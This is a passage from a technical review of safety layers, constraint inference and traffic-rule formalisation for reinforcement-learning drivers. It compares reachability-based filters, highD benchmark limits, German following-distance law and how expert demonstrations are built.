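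Wang and Althoff's own layer calculates the reachable sets of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles. It removes every state in which the ego vehicle could collide, then picks the trajectory in the remaining corridor that is closest to the one the policy proposed. Each plan covers 2 s and must end in an invariably safe state, from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely if everyone else obeys traffic law. Wang and Althoff call this legal safety.

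They first tested the layer with random actions in 2,816 highD scenarios. The ego vehicle never caused a collision or left the road, though 11.5 percent of runs ended in collisions that other vehicles caused. Since even random actions caused no collisions, a rate of zero for collisions caused by the ego vehicle gives no information about the policy when a layer like this is active. The goal-reaching rate is more useful, because the random policy reached the goal in only 24 percent of scenarios and ran out of time in 47 percent.

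In 16.5 percent of the scenarios, the layer could not find a safe plan even at the start. Wang and Althoff removed these before training, which left 2,352 scenarios. A human driver had started from the same state in each removed scenario, so the tests leave out some situations that people handle in ordinary traffic. These probably include many of the tightest gaps, where a comparison with a human driver would be most interesting.

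The layer was also too slow, taking 473 ms on average when the car was supposed to replan every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to be faster.

A layer that looks only one step ahead can also leave the car without any permitted action. Suppose h is the gap to a stationary truck and γ is 1 per second. A car 20 m away at 20 m/s just satisfies the condition. But the gap is shrinking at 20 m/s, so the permitted speed is falling at 20 m/s², and no ordinary car can brake that hard. Wang's barrier avoids this problem because its safe distance already includes the distance needed for braking.

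Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve the problem by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. Their barrier is the smallest margin in this prediction. The method allows an action only if it preserves enough of this margin, so the cars always have a safe way to stop. In simulated tests based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, their policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14 percent shorter than the human drivers'.

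However, Xu and colleagues assume that all the automated vehicles cooperate and exchange their positions and routes without delay. Set-based prediction is cautious because it has to allow for anything another vehicle might do, and sharing routes greatly reduces those possibilities. The time saved in the roundabout therefore does not show that a single automated car among human drivers could do as well.

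### Intersections

A highway driver mostly has to watch vehicles going in the same direction, but at an intersection, vehicles also cross the ego vehicle's path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extended the 2020 layer to three intersections in Aachen from inD, the urban counterpart of highD.

For each nearby vehicle, the new layer finds the conflict zone, the area where that vehicle's possible routes overlap with the ego vehicle's lane. It calculates the earliest the other vehicle could get there and treats the zone as blocked from then on. An action is safe only if the ego vehicle can stop before the zone or get out of it in time. The policy has 63 regular actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the intersection and seven accelerations.

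Agents without the layer collided in 1.4 to 7.2 percent of test scenarios, depending on the intersection, and reached the goal in 44 to 75 percent. Agents with the layer never caused a collision but reached the goal in only 25 to 30 percent.

Most of this loss came from the check for crossing traffic. With only that check, agents reached the goal in 30 to 52 percent of scenarios. With only the check for vehicles in the same and adjacent lanes, they reached it in 55 to 76 percent, and at two of the three intersections they did better than agents without any checks. But agents with only one check still collided in 1.9 to 4.9 percent of scenarios, so both are necessary.

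The layer didn't account for traffic lights or signs, so it had to assume that crossing vehicles might not stop. At a fourth, more complex junction, the agent mostly stood still, and the researchers left that junction out. They expect adding urban traffic rules to make the agent less cautious, because the layer could then rule out more of what other drivers might do.

### Checking a language model's decisions

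*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions by a large language model. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The software translates each pair into a logical formula and checks whether the car can carry out the actions without entering an area that another vehicle could occupy. The car follows the first pair that passes, or a fail-safe plan if none passes.

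In one example, the car was approaching an intersection at 7.7 m/s and had been instructed to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The check showed that after 2.4 s the car would have no position left that avoided the car ahead. The second choice, moving right at a constant speed, failed for the same reason. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passed.

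Lin and colleagues then let the system drive in highway-env, a simple simulator with reactive traffic, and compared most-likely with set-based prediction. They did 30 runs in each of three traffic settings and counted a run as a success if the car drove until the end of the run without a collision. They also tried adding three German traffic rules to the check, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits.

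| Prediction | Traffic rules in the check | Successful runs | Time steps under the fail-safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | No | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Most likely | Yes | 97–100% | 25–26% |
| Set-based | No | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| Set-based | Yes | 100% | 26–27% |

Without the traffic rules, 18 of the 90 runs with most-likely prediction ended in a collision, compared with none of the 90 with set-based prediction. The two versions also had different time horizons, 3 s and 1.6 s, so the type of prediction may not explain the whole difference. DiLu, a language-model driver without such a check, succeeded in 53 to 93 percent of runs.

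In this test, obeying the traffic rules reduced the distance driven much more than avoiding collisions did. In the lightest traffic, the car covered 114 m per run with set-based prediction, about the same as with most-likely prediction, but only 86 m when the traffic rules were added. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard for the first few steps to restore the legal distance.

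The checks took 33 ms on average, while GPT-4o took more than 5 s to answer, so the language model is the bottleneck in this system.

### When other drivers break the assumptions

Critics object that the guarantee holds only if other drivers stay within the assumed limits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a layer that masks actions that would violate a safe distance. This protects against a car that brakes suddenly but not against one that forces its way into the lane. In normal multi-lane traffic in the simulator CARLA, the ego vehicle had no collisions. When nearby cars sometimes forced a lane change, it collided in 13.4 percent of runs, even though it never drove faster than 10 m/s.

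The layer still reduced collisions after its guarantee had failed. In a two-lane version of the test with forced lane changes, the full system collided in 7 percent of runs. When Yan and colleagues removed the component that blocks unsafe actions, the system collided in 61 percent.

Supporters reply that a layer can adapt when someone breaks the rules. If a car cuts in illegally, Wang's layer may be unable to restore the safe distance within one time step. It then drops the safe-distance requirement for the car behind, requiring only that the two don't collide, and restores the gap ahead as quickly as it can. Wang and Althoff's software drops an assumption about other drivers once it detects a violation. If the software can no longer find a safe plan, the car finishes the last verified one and then brakes or accelerates as hard as possible. These measures make a crash less likely but can't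 guarantee that the car will avoid one.

Even if every driver obeys the law, the layer depends on limits that someone has to choose, such as how hard a car can brake. Krasowski and colleagues point out that setting these limits too wide leaves the ego vehicle little room, while setting them too narrow may exclude what a real driver does. They propose conformance testing, which compares the predicted sets with recorded motion. If a recorded car ever leaves its predicted set, the limits are too narrow. They cite an earlier test of this kind for a pedestrian model but report none for their highway predictions.

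A conformance test is also finite, so it can't prove that no driver will ever exceed the limits. But it tests a much simpler claim than a collision rate does. Engineers understand well how tyres and road surfaces limit braking, whereas nobody can predict how a neural network will respond to a new situation. The argument is weaker for assumptions that people obey the law, because people sometimes break it.

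### Perfect perception

These experiments also assume that the car has accurate positions for all other road users. Yan and colleagues read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator. In their urban tests, Krasowski and colleagues used exact positions and speeds, assumed that nothing blocked the view, and removed all pedestrians and cyclists.

The software can handle small measurement errors by enlarging its sets. Berghaus and colleagues found a typical speed difference of 0.45 m/s in their drone data. If another car's measured speed is off by that much, its predicted position after 2 s is off by 0.9 m, and the software can add 0.9 m on each side. Wang and Althoff already allow for errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s in the ego vehicle's own position and speed.

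A vehicle that the sensors miss is a more serious problem, because the layer calculates no set for it. Similarly, vehicles in the urban data sometimes entered the recording close to the ego vehicle just after the first safety check. Krasowski and colleagues excluded these scenarios because the new vehicles could cause collisions. On a real road, a car can appear just as suddenly from behind a parked truck.

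### How much caution is necessary

The agents in the 2020 study drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers they replaced, so the layer did not slow them down in general. Krasowski and colleagues found that the excess caution appears mainly in dense traffic, where the predicted areas of the surrounding vehicles cover most of the road. Human drivers change lanes there expecting others to make room, but the layer can't count on that because it allows for everything the other vehicles could do.

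Some of the caution comes from the way layers use their backup manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, criticises them for judging the planner's intended manoeuvre only through the backup. For example, a car might be able to complete a lane change safely but not to brake hard halfway through. A layer that requires safe braking at every moment would reject the lane change, even though the plan involved no braking.

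## Who decides what counts as safe driving

Even if a planner checks every action, someone has to decide how close it may safely get to other vehicles. Recordings such as highD contain positions and speeds but don't label driving as safe or dangerous. Researchers who build a test from them can choose the limits themselves, infer them from how people drive, or take them from traffic law.

The choice can change whether the same driving counts as safe. Suppose a car follows another with a gap of 20 m while both drive at 40 m/s (144 km/h). It satisfies both constraints that Liu and colleagues set for their highway tasks, a speed of at most 40 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m. But its time headway is half a second, while they cite two seconds as the usual recommendation.

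### Limits chosen by the benchmark's designers

Liu and colleagues wanted to test whether an algorithm can infer a hidden constraint by working out which of the policy's 76 inputs matters and where the threshold lies. The test doesn't depend on whether 20 m is a safe distance. Like the robots' barriers, the threshold only has to be one that an agent has an incentive to break and is able to respect.

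Liu and colleagues first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to the limits in most countries. However, each run starts at the recorded car's speed, and many cars were already driving above these limits. Those runs count as violations before the policy acts, so no algorithm can prevent them. They therefore raised the limit to 40 m/s. A grace period might also have solved the problem, since a car that starts at 38 m/s and slows down at 2 m/s² reaches 35 m/s in 1.5 s.

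Liu and colleagues also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 m. The average speed in highD is about 30 m/s, so the two-second recommendation works out at 60 m. But even an agent that was given the limit often drove off the road to keep such a large distance. They settled on 20 m, a third of the recommended distance and a headway of 0.67 s at 30 m/s. They chose this limit because the agent couldn't learn to keep a larger one, so the choice isn't evidence that 20 m is enough.

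Even the relaxed limits don't fit every scenario. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the limits arbitrarily chosen and point out that some cars already break them in the starting state. Even an expert agent trained with the true constraint can't avoid all violations. Some violations in these tasks are therefore caused by the scenarios, and the published rates don't show how many.

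The distance limit is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe it as a distance to other vehicles, without restricting it to the car ahead. If it also covers vehicles in neighbouring lanes, a policy can't overtake without breaking the limit.

### Results on the speed and distance tasks

Liu and colleagues ran the same four inference algorithms as in their robot tests. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

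| Algorithm | Speed: violation rate | Speed: feasible reward | Distance: violation rate | Distance: feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% ± 9 | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19% ± 11 | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
| BC2L | 33% ± 15 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33% ± 15 | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
| MECL | 31% ± 15 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41% ± 17 | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| VICRL | 24% ± 12 | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31% ± 15 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

It is unclear how many test runs these figures come from. Liu and colleagues say 100 in their main results and 50 in the appendix, although the averages are almost identical.

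GACL's violation rates may be low partly because it often left the road, which ended the run early and gave it less time to speed or tailgate. CommonRoad-RL's sparse reward subtracts 20 points for leaving the road. If Liu and colleagues used a similar penalty, average rewards of −19 and −17 would mean that GACL left the road in most of its runs.

The other three algorithms differ little compared with the spread. Liu and colleagues tested each algorithm against VICRL, the one they propose. In the speed task, there was no significant difference in reward between VICRL and either BC2L or MECL, or in violation rate between VICRL and GACL. In the distance task, VICRL's violation rate didn't differ significantly from BC2L's (p = 0.055).

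Some of the differences they did mark as significant are doubtful too. As in the robot tasks, they compared runs from one seed at a time, and here they had only three seeds. With a standard deviation of about 11 points, an average over three seeds is uncertain by more than 6 points. VICRL's 2.4-point lead over MECL in the distance task was significant in their test (p = 0.049) but could easily disappear with three other seeds.

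Liu and colleagues name collisions as another main weakness. None of the algorithms reliably prevented them, especially in the distance task. A car that always stays 20 m from the others can't hit one, but the policies broke this limit in 19 to 41 percent of runs. A crash and a run in which the distance briefly shrinks to 19 m count equally toward the violation rate. To judge safety, a reader would need the two kinds of run counted separately.

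In another experiment, the policies had to satisfy both limits at once. The violation rates stayed about the same, but the rewards fell substantially.

### Newer algorithms, same limits

Baert and colleagues suspected that the earlier algorithms performed poorly because their statistical model suits environments without randomness. On a highway, a driver has to act before knowing what the others will do. Baert and colleagues' method uses causal entropy, so it models each action as depending only on what the driver could know at that moment. They report that it outperformed GACL, MECL and VICRL by a large margin in both highway tasks, with ten seeds per method.

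Their violation rates, which they show only as curves, are not comparable with those in the table. Liu and colleagues count the share of runs with a violation, while Baert and colleagues count the share of time steps and stop each test run at the first violation. A car that breaks the limit in its first step therefore has a rate of 100 percent, and one that breaks it in its 200th step has a rate of 0.5 percent. Liu and colleagues would count each as one run with a violation.

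*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose how cautious the inferred constraint should be. At a confidence level of 70 percent, the constraint should have a 70 percent chance of being at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the method has to infer a very strict constraint to reach that confidence, but it can relax the constraint as more demonstrations arrive. On the two highway tasks, it had fewer violations and higher rewards than all four older algorithms. The team repeated the training 50 times, so lucky seeds are a much less likely explanation for the results than in the original benchmark.

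In the experiments, the "true" constraint is still 20 m or 40 m/s, so a cautious result at this confidence level means only that the algorithm probably inferred a distance of 20 m or more. Subramanian and colleagues describe how the method could find a minimum gap d for real driving, but they reverse the inequality. They write that the true safe gap would be at least d in 90 percent of cases, which would usually make d too small. By their own definition, d should be at least as large as the true gap. They also acknowledge that a policy trained with the method may still break the true constraint.

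Subramanian and colleagues suggest another meaning for a learned constraint: the share of people who would judge a trajectory to be safe. That would be a real alternative to a designer's threshold, but the algorithm estimates the share from demonstrations, without asking people. In these tasks, the demonstrations come from an agent trained with the designer's limits.

### What German law requires

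A fixed limit of 20 m ignores speed, as does the distance term in the CommonRoad competition's cost function. German traffic law avoids this problem by generally requiring drivers to stay far enough back that they can stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly.

To turn this rule into a formula, suppose that both cars can brake at the same rate a and that the driver behind needs a reaction time t. The smallest safe distance is then

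d_safe = v·t + v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_lead is the speed of the car ahead. The first term is the distance the car behind covers before its driver reacts. The second is its braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the car ahead, which gives the car behind extra room.

If a car travels at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.32 s and both cars braking at 11.5 m/s², it covers 9.6 m before it starts to brake. Its braking distance is 12.0 m longer than that of the car ahead, so the safe distance is 21.6 m. This is close to Liu and colleagues' 20 m, but only because these illustrative values are very favourable. Few drivers react in a third of a second, and most cars can't brake as hard as 11.5 m/s². With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance at the same speeds is 47 m.

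The table compares the four standards, with all distances in metres.

| Situation | Fixed limit | Two-second advice | Formula with 0.32 s, 11.5 m/s² | Formula with 1 s, 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s | 20 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| 30 m/s behind a car at 30 m/s | 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s | 20 | 60 | 22 | 47 |
| 30 m/s behind a stationary car | 20 | 60 | 49 | 86 |

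Only the formula accounts for the speed of the car ahead. The two-second advice is stricter than either version of the formula when both cars drive at 30 m/s, but it can leave the driver 26 m short when the car ahead is stationary.

The law doesn't specify the reaction time or the braking rate, so a researcher who uses it still has to choose both. In the second row, that choice triples the required distance. But engineers can measure how hard a car brakes and how long its planner takes to respond, and others can check the results, whereas no measurement of the car could show that 20 m is the right limit at every speed.

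### From legal text to logic

Legal wording is often vague on purpose. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) gives the example of the word "generally" in the distance rule, which allows exceptions such as setting off after waiting in traffic. The researchers wrote two versions of the rule. One reports a violation only if the rule certainly applies, for instance because neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. The other reports compliance only if compliance is certain. A car that follows too closely at 8 m/s may then be neither definitely in violation nor definitely compliant, an uncertainty that a single threshold would hide.

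To apply such a rule to a whole drive, researchers write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a situation changes over time. Lin and colleagues use it for the traffic rules in their check on a language model's decisions, because the model might interpret a rule differently if it received it in words. With the usual exception for cars that cut in, the distance rule looks roughly like this:

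always( a car is ahead in the same lane AND it has not just cut in ⇒ gap > d_safe )

If another car cuts in, the driver behind has a set time to restore the following distance. The speed task had no such grace period.

In signal temporal logic, a rule also has a robustness, a number that measures by how much a drive satisfies or breaks it. For the distance rule, this can be the smallest value of the gap minus the safe distance, d_safe, during the drive. If the safe distance is 21.6 m throughout and the smallest gap is 25 m, the robustness is 3.4. If the smallest gap is 18 m, it is −3.6. A violation rate would show only that the first drive passed and the second failed.

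Written rules can also cover things that a designer might forget. A policy that drives at 10 m/s on the highway satisfies Liu and colleagues' speed limit but breaks the German rule against holding up traffic.

Some rules are harder to formalise than others. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveys earlier attempts and found several versions of the safe distance but much less on manoeuvres such as overtaking and the zipper merge, where cars from two lanes take turns. It also mentions that lawyers analyse recorded drives to determine liability. A rule written in temporal logic could be used both for planning and for judging recorded drives, so that a planner and a human driver would have to meet the same standard.

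### Traffic rules on highD

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) applied three German traffic rules to 100 highD scenarios. The car has to keep a safe distance, stay in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign, and not drive faster than the traffic to its left. The last rule has exceptions, for example when the traffic on the left is in a queue and the car is only slightly faster.

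Their planner plans only 2 s ahead, which is too short for some of these rules. If the car is halfway past a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes within range, it may have no legal maneuver left. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate how well the car will comply in the longer term from each possible position. The network's training reward was the robustness of the rule plus a bonus for progress. The planner then favors trajectories through positions with high estimates.

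Rules can conflict, so Huang, Mair and colleagues ranked them, with the safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule about traffic on the left last. If the car could only return to the right lane by squeezing in too closely behind the truck, it should stay on the left and pass the sign illegally. Most people would probably agree. Each rule comes from the law, but the ranking is the researchers' own judgement.

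The recordings also lack some information the rules require. The highD scenarios have no signs prohibiting overtaking, so the researchers placed one at random in each scenario. They also dropped some exceptions to the rule about traffic on the left, because the data have no ramps or broad lane markings.

The results are maps of the network's estimates along the road. With a sign at 300 m, a conventional planner that could detect signs from 50 m away began to avoid the left lane at 250 m. The network's estimates began to fall at about 230 m, and they fell earlier for positions further to the left, from which a car needs longer to move over. This behaviour is sensible, but Huang, Mair and colleagues report no violation rates, so it is unclear how many violations the network would prevent. The network's estimates were also unstable for the rule about traffic on the left, which depends most on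 what other drivers do.

### Learning the limits from drivers

The best argument for using drivers' behaviour is that people adapt to conditions that neither designers nor the law have quantified. Liu and colleagues mention that drivers leave more room behind trucks and slow down on crowded roads. Kruber and colleagues found that headways in highD shrank as traffic grew denser. A constraint learned from such data could vary with the situation, but the two highway tasks test only fixed thresholds.

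Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learned a constraint from one of the inD intersection recordings. Their model gives every change from one moment to the next a cost φ, which is low for changes that are common among human drivers:

p(next state | current state) ∝ exp(−φ)

The planner may only choose changes with a cost of at most 0.05. Geng and colleagues tested the planner on 1,047 highD trajectories without retraining it and report that it broke the learned constraint in 0.00 percent of cases.

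The rate of zero shows only that the planner follows the learned constraint, which it uses as a condition for its own trajectories. It would do so even if the constraint were wrong. On another inD recording, a different planner also had a rate of 0.00 percent for the learned constraint, yet it broke the limits on speed and vehicle dynamics 32 percent of the time. In the highD test, the rate for the constraint labelled "collision" was 4.58 percent. Geng and colleagues define that constraint as a minimum distance of 10 m, so the figure may include close following as well as crashes.

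The designers still made many of the decisions. Geng and colleagues chose the 10 m distance, the maximum cost of 0.05 and the speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). That limit makes sense at an urban intersection, but it is about half the average speed in highD.

Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, combine human examples with explicit labels. Their planner proposes several trajectories at each moment. During training, a trajectory gets the label 0 if it leads to a collision, leaves the map, or keeps the car standing still when it could safely move. The trajectory closest to the human driver's gets the label 1, and the rest get no label. A network learns from these labels to give each trajectory τ a constraint value c(τ) between 0 and 1, which changes the probability that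 the planner chooses it:

P(τ) = c(τ)·exp(r(τ)) / Σ c(τᵢ)·exp(r(τᵢ))

The score r is higher for trajectories that resemble human driving. Suppose the planner has two trajectories to choose from, with scores of 2 and 1. Without the constraint, it chooses the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time. If that trajectory looks dangerous and has a constraint value of 0.1, while the other has 0.9, the probability of choosing it falls to 23 percent.

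The team tested the method on inD and on TrafficJams, a dataset of congested highway traffic. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Labels used in training | inD: collided | inD: reached goal without collision | TrafficJams: collided | TrafficJams: reached goal without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 60.3% | 36.9% | 61.7% |
| Collision | 22.9% | 67.0% | 30.5% | 68.6% |
| Collision, off the map | 23.1% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 66.9% |
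| Collision, off the map, standing still | 24.6% | 69.2% | 27.1% | 67.8% |

The constraints clearly helped, though the car still crashed in about a quarter of scenarios. On inD, adding the label for standing still helped more cars reach their goal but also slightly increased collisions. Somebody has to decide whether that is a good trade, because the human trajectories don't show whether it is. Although Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues describe the constraints as learned from experts, they chose the three kinds of bad driving themselves, and the human drivers supplied only the examples of good driving.

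Learned constraints are easier to judge when they take the form of written rules. *ILCL* infers constraints in temporal logic from demonstrations, so a person can read them and compare them with the law, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

### When drivers and the law disagree

Researchers can't assume that recorded drivers obey the law. Whether drivers keep the legal distance depends heavily on the reaction time assumed in the formula. If both cars drive at the same speed, the two braking distances cancel and the required headway equals the reaction time. A driver with a 1 s headway, typical after a cut-in in highD, then complies if the formula assumes 0.32 s but not if it assumes 1.2 s.

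The shortest headways after a cut-in, about 0.1 s, are too short if both cars are travelling at the same speed, even with a reaction time of 0.32 s. But if the car that cut in is 5 m/s faster, the formula with the favourable values requires no gap, because that car needs much longer to stop. The driver behind also has time to restore the distance. Counting short headways would therefore overstate how many drivers break the rule.

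Wang and Althoff removed 16.5 percent of their highD scenarios because their safety layer found no safe plan at the start. The recorded drivers didn't necessarily break the law in those scenarios, because the layer also has to allow for what other vehicles might do next and for the limits of its own planning method. But the result does mean that a planner can fail a legal test while driving much as people do.

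The law is the best starting point of the three for a claim about safety on real roads. Its requirements vary with speed, it applies to everyone, and people outside the research team can dispute a researcher's interpretation of it. Designers' limits are still useful for testing whether an algorithm can find a hidden threshold. Drivers' behaviour can show where hardly anyone follows a formal rule, which may mean that the rule is too strict or that the drivers are taking risks.

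Researchers can apply more than one standard, because highD contains the gap and both cars' speeds at every moment. Anyone who repeats the distance task could calculate the legal distance for several reaction times alongside the 20 m limit, and do the same for the human driver the policy replaced. If a policy broke the legal rule in 30 percent of scenarios, it would matter whether the human drivers broke it in 5 percent or 40 percent.

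## Expert data and suboptimal data

If the drivers in a recording break a distance rule in 40 percent of scenarios, a policy that copies them perfectly will break it about as often. A policy's violation rate therefore depends on both the training algorithm and the driving in the training data, so researchers may disagree about an algorithm's safety because they trained it on different data.

The data come from four kinds of source. Some researchers use recordings of people, while others train an agent that knows the true constraint and record its runs. Others degrade an agent or let it act at random to find out how much an algorithm depends on good examples. Some datasets mix good and bad driving without labels, as any large collection of ordinary traffic probably does.

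### Low reward and broken constraints

Researchers call a demonstration suboptimal if it earns too little reward, breaks a constraint, or both. Suppose the speed limit is 40 m/s and the reward favours fast progress. A driver going 25 m/s on an empty road obeys the limit but earns little reward, while one going 45 m/s earns more but breaks the limit.

For constraint inference, these flaws cause opposite errors. The algorithm assumes that the driver wanted the reward, so it may infer a constraint against driving faster than 25 m/s. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) expect that their own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would find other constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal. The drivers in highD who may have slowed down for an exit outside the picture could cause this kind of error.

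When some demonstrations break the true constraints, the inferred constraint is too loose. In the earlier example with three routes, the expert always took route C, so the algorithm forbade square X on route A and square Y on route B. Now suppose that one demonstration in 100 takes route A. Forbidding X would give that demonstration, and therefore the whole set, a probability of zero. The algorithm can then forbid only Y, which gives route C a probability of 0.12, even though the expert avoided X 99 times out of 100.

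Later methods tolerate such mistakes because their network outputs a value between 0 and 1 for how permissible an action is. In this example, the network can give X a value of about 0.001, and the policy then takes route A in 1 percent of runs, as often as the demonstrations do. But if 80 percent of the demonstrations take route A, the same method will learn to take it 80 percent of the time, because nothing in the data marks those runs as mistakes.

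### How Liu and colleagues made their experts

Liu and colleagues trained an agent that knew the true constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier and a cost of 1 for every step that broke it. They took their demonstrations from this agent and kept only the runs without a violation. They collected runs until they had "enough trajectories", but they don't specify the number in their description of the procedure.

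The result is an expert at respecting one constraint, but Liu and colleagues point out that its runs may not earn the highest possible reward. In some of the easier tasks, the inference algorithms outperformed it.

Discarding runs also changes what the demonstrations show. The filter removes every highway run that starts with the car above the speed limit or too close to another vehicle, so the demonstrations never show how to slow down from 42 to 40 m/s or reopen a gap of 15 m. The filter also keeps runs that were safe only by luck. A run in which the agent follows at 21 m stays in the dataset if the car ahead happens not to brake, and an algorithm that learns from it cannot tell whether the agent was careful or lucky.

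A trained agent produced these demonstrations, and the recorded people drive only the surrounding cars. Liu and colleagues ruled out recorded drivers as experts because the drivers' exact constraints are unknown. However, they introduce the highway task as a test of whether a car can follow constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories, which could suggest that people supplied the demonstrations.

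When a later paper reports that an algorithm "learned from highD", the reader has to check whether it learned from human drivers or from a trained agent. Recovering a 20 m limit from an agent trained to respect exactly that limit is much easier than learning from people, whose limits vary from driver to driver.

### When the demonstrations break the constraint

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens without the filter. They made the expert take random actions while it generated the demonstrations, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained violations. Then they ran the same four inference algorithms.

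As the share of violating trajectories grew, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and collected less feasible reward. GACL and BC2L were the most vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply when 80 percent of the trajectories violated the constraint. VICRL, the method Liu and colleagues propose, was less robust than MECL, although VICRL's treatment of uncertainty is meant to make it cautious.

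GACL's weakness may come from its logarithmic penalty, which is severe only when the network's output is close to zero. If the demonstrations include forbidden actions, the output stays higher. An output of 0.2 subtracts only 1.6 points from the reward, and a robot may earn more than that by crossing the barrier.

The experiment has three limits as evidence about driving:

- Liu and colleagues ran it only on the five simulated robots. Nobody can read from it how the algorithms would cope with flawed demonstrations on a highway.
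- Random actions make a robot clumsy as well as disobedient, so the demonstrations probably lost reward too. The results don't separate the effects of the two flaws.
- The percentages count trajectories. A run that crosses the barrier for one step counts the same as a run that stays behind it for hundreds of steps.

Human violations also differ from random ones. A driver who tailgates usually wants to overtake. An inference algorithm models people as pursuing reward, so deliberate tailgating looks like strong evidence that short gaps are allowed. Random errors bring no consistent gain, so they may be easier to treat as noise.

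### Inferring a constraint from recorded drivers

Gaurav and colleagues did use human drivers as experts. All four also co-wrote the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues. They took about 100 trajectories that cross the whole stretch of road from one highD scenario, although their list of settings gives 50 trajectories for every dataset. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration. The constraint network received the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle in front, measured from centre to centre.

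They compared their method with two others, one of them a version of generative adversarial learning like GACL. All three inferred that the required distance grows with speed:

| Speed | Gaurav and colleagues' method | The other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | about 60–80 m | about 60–80 m |
| Close to 40 m/s | 125–150 m | 160–180 m |

This is more sensible than a fixed limit of 20 m. But the distances correspond to time gaps of about 3 to 4.5 s, well above both the recommended 2 s and the headway of around 1 s that is most common after a cut-in in highD. The methods also marked some of the recorded drivers' own positions as forbidden, though Gaurav and colleagues' method did so less often than the other two.

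The inferred distances may be too large because the drivers in this one scenario rarely came close to each other, and the algorithm may have treated rare gaps as ones the drivers were avoiding. Nobody can check this against the true constraint, which is unknown for highD. In their gridworld, pole-balancing and robot tasks, Gaurav and colleagues knew the constraint and could calculate the error of the inferred one. Their method had the smallest error in every task. On highD they could only judge whether the result looked plausible, which illustrates why Liu and colleagues preferred artificial experts.

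Gaurav and colleagues also used about 1,000 lane changes from exiD, the sister dataset of highway entries and exits, selecting ones with no other vehicles around. From these they inferred how fast a car may move sideways at each distance from its target lane. Under the constraint their method learned, a car far from the lane has to move towards it, while a car close to it may move either way. The other two methods found no satisfactory constraint. Because there was no surrounding traffic, the experiment doesn't test whether the method can learn when a lane change would endanger someone else.

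### Learning to change lanes from highD

A policy can also learn from recorded drivers without copying them. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) used highD to learn what tends to happen after a lane change, but they defined the reward and constraints themselves. Every two seconds, their policy chooses whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right. The reward is higher the closer the car is to its desired speed.

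The method estimates a value Q for each action, the total discounted reward that the car can expect afterwards. During training, it moves its estimate towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the safe actions a′ only

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The restriction to safe actions matters even if a safety layer will block unsafe actions on the road. Suppose a car has to choose between two branches. The first leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state, or to a reward of 1 by a safe route. The second leads safely to a reward of 2. A policy that ignored safety during training heads for the 3, has its way blocked, and ends up with 1. A policy trained with the restricted target gives the first branch a value of only 1 and chooses the second.

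Kalweit and colleagues took the 5 s before and after each lane change in highD and divided them into steps of 2 s. This gave them about 20,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. About 5,000 of the actions were lane changes. In highD as a whole, judging by the total driving time and number of lane changes, a driver changes lanes only about once every two and a half minutes. A policy that imitated the selected data would therefore change lanes far too often. Q-learning can avoid this because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of how often the drivers chose it.

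The team then tested the policy in the simulator SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it did as well as policies trained on simulated data, but with 50 or more it did worse. The simulated data contained 500,000 transitions, 25 times as many as the highD data, and came from a policy that acted at random. The gap could be due to the smaller amount of highD data, to differences between German highways and SUMO, or to a lack of very dense traffic in the selected recordings.

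The highD policy also did better than a simulation-trained policy whose unsafe actions were blocked only during driving. That was a weak baseline, since such policies never changed lanes in the main experiment.

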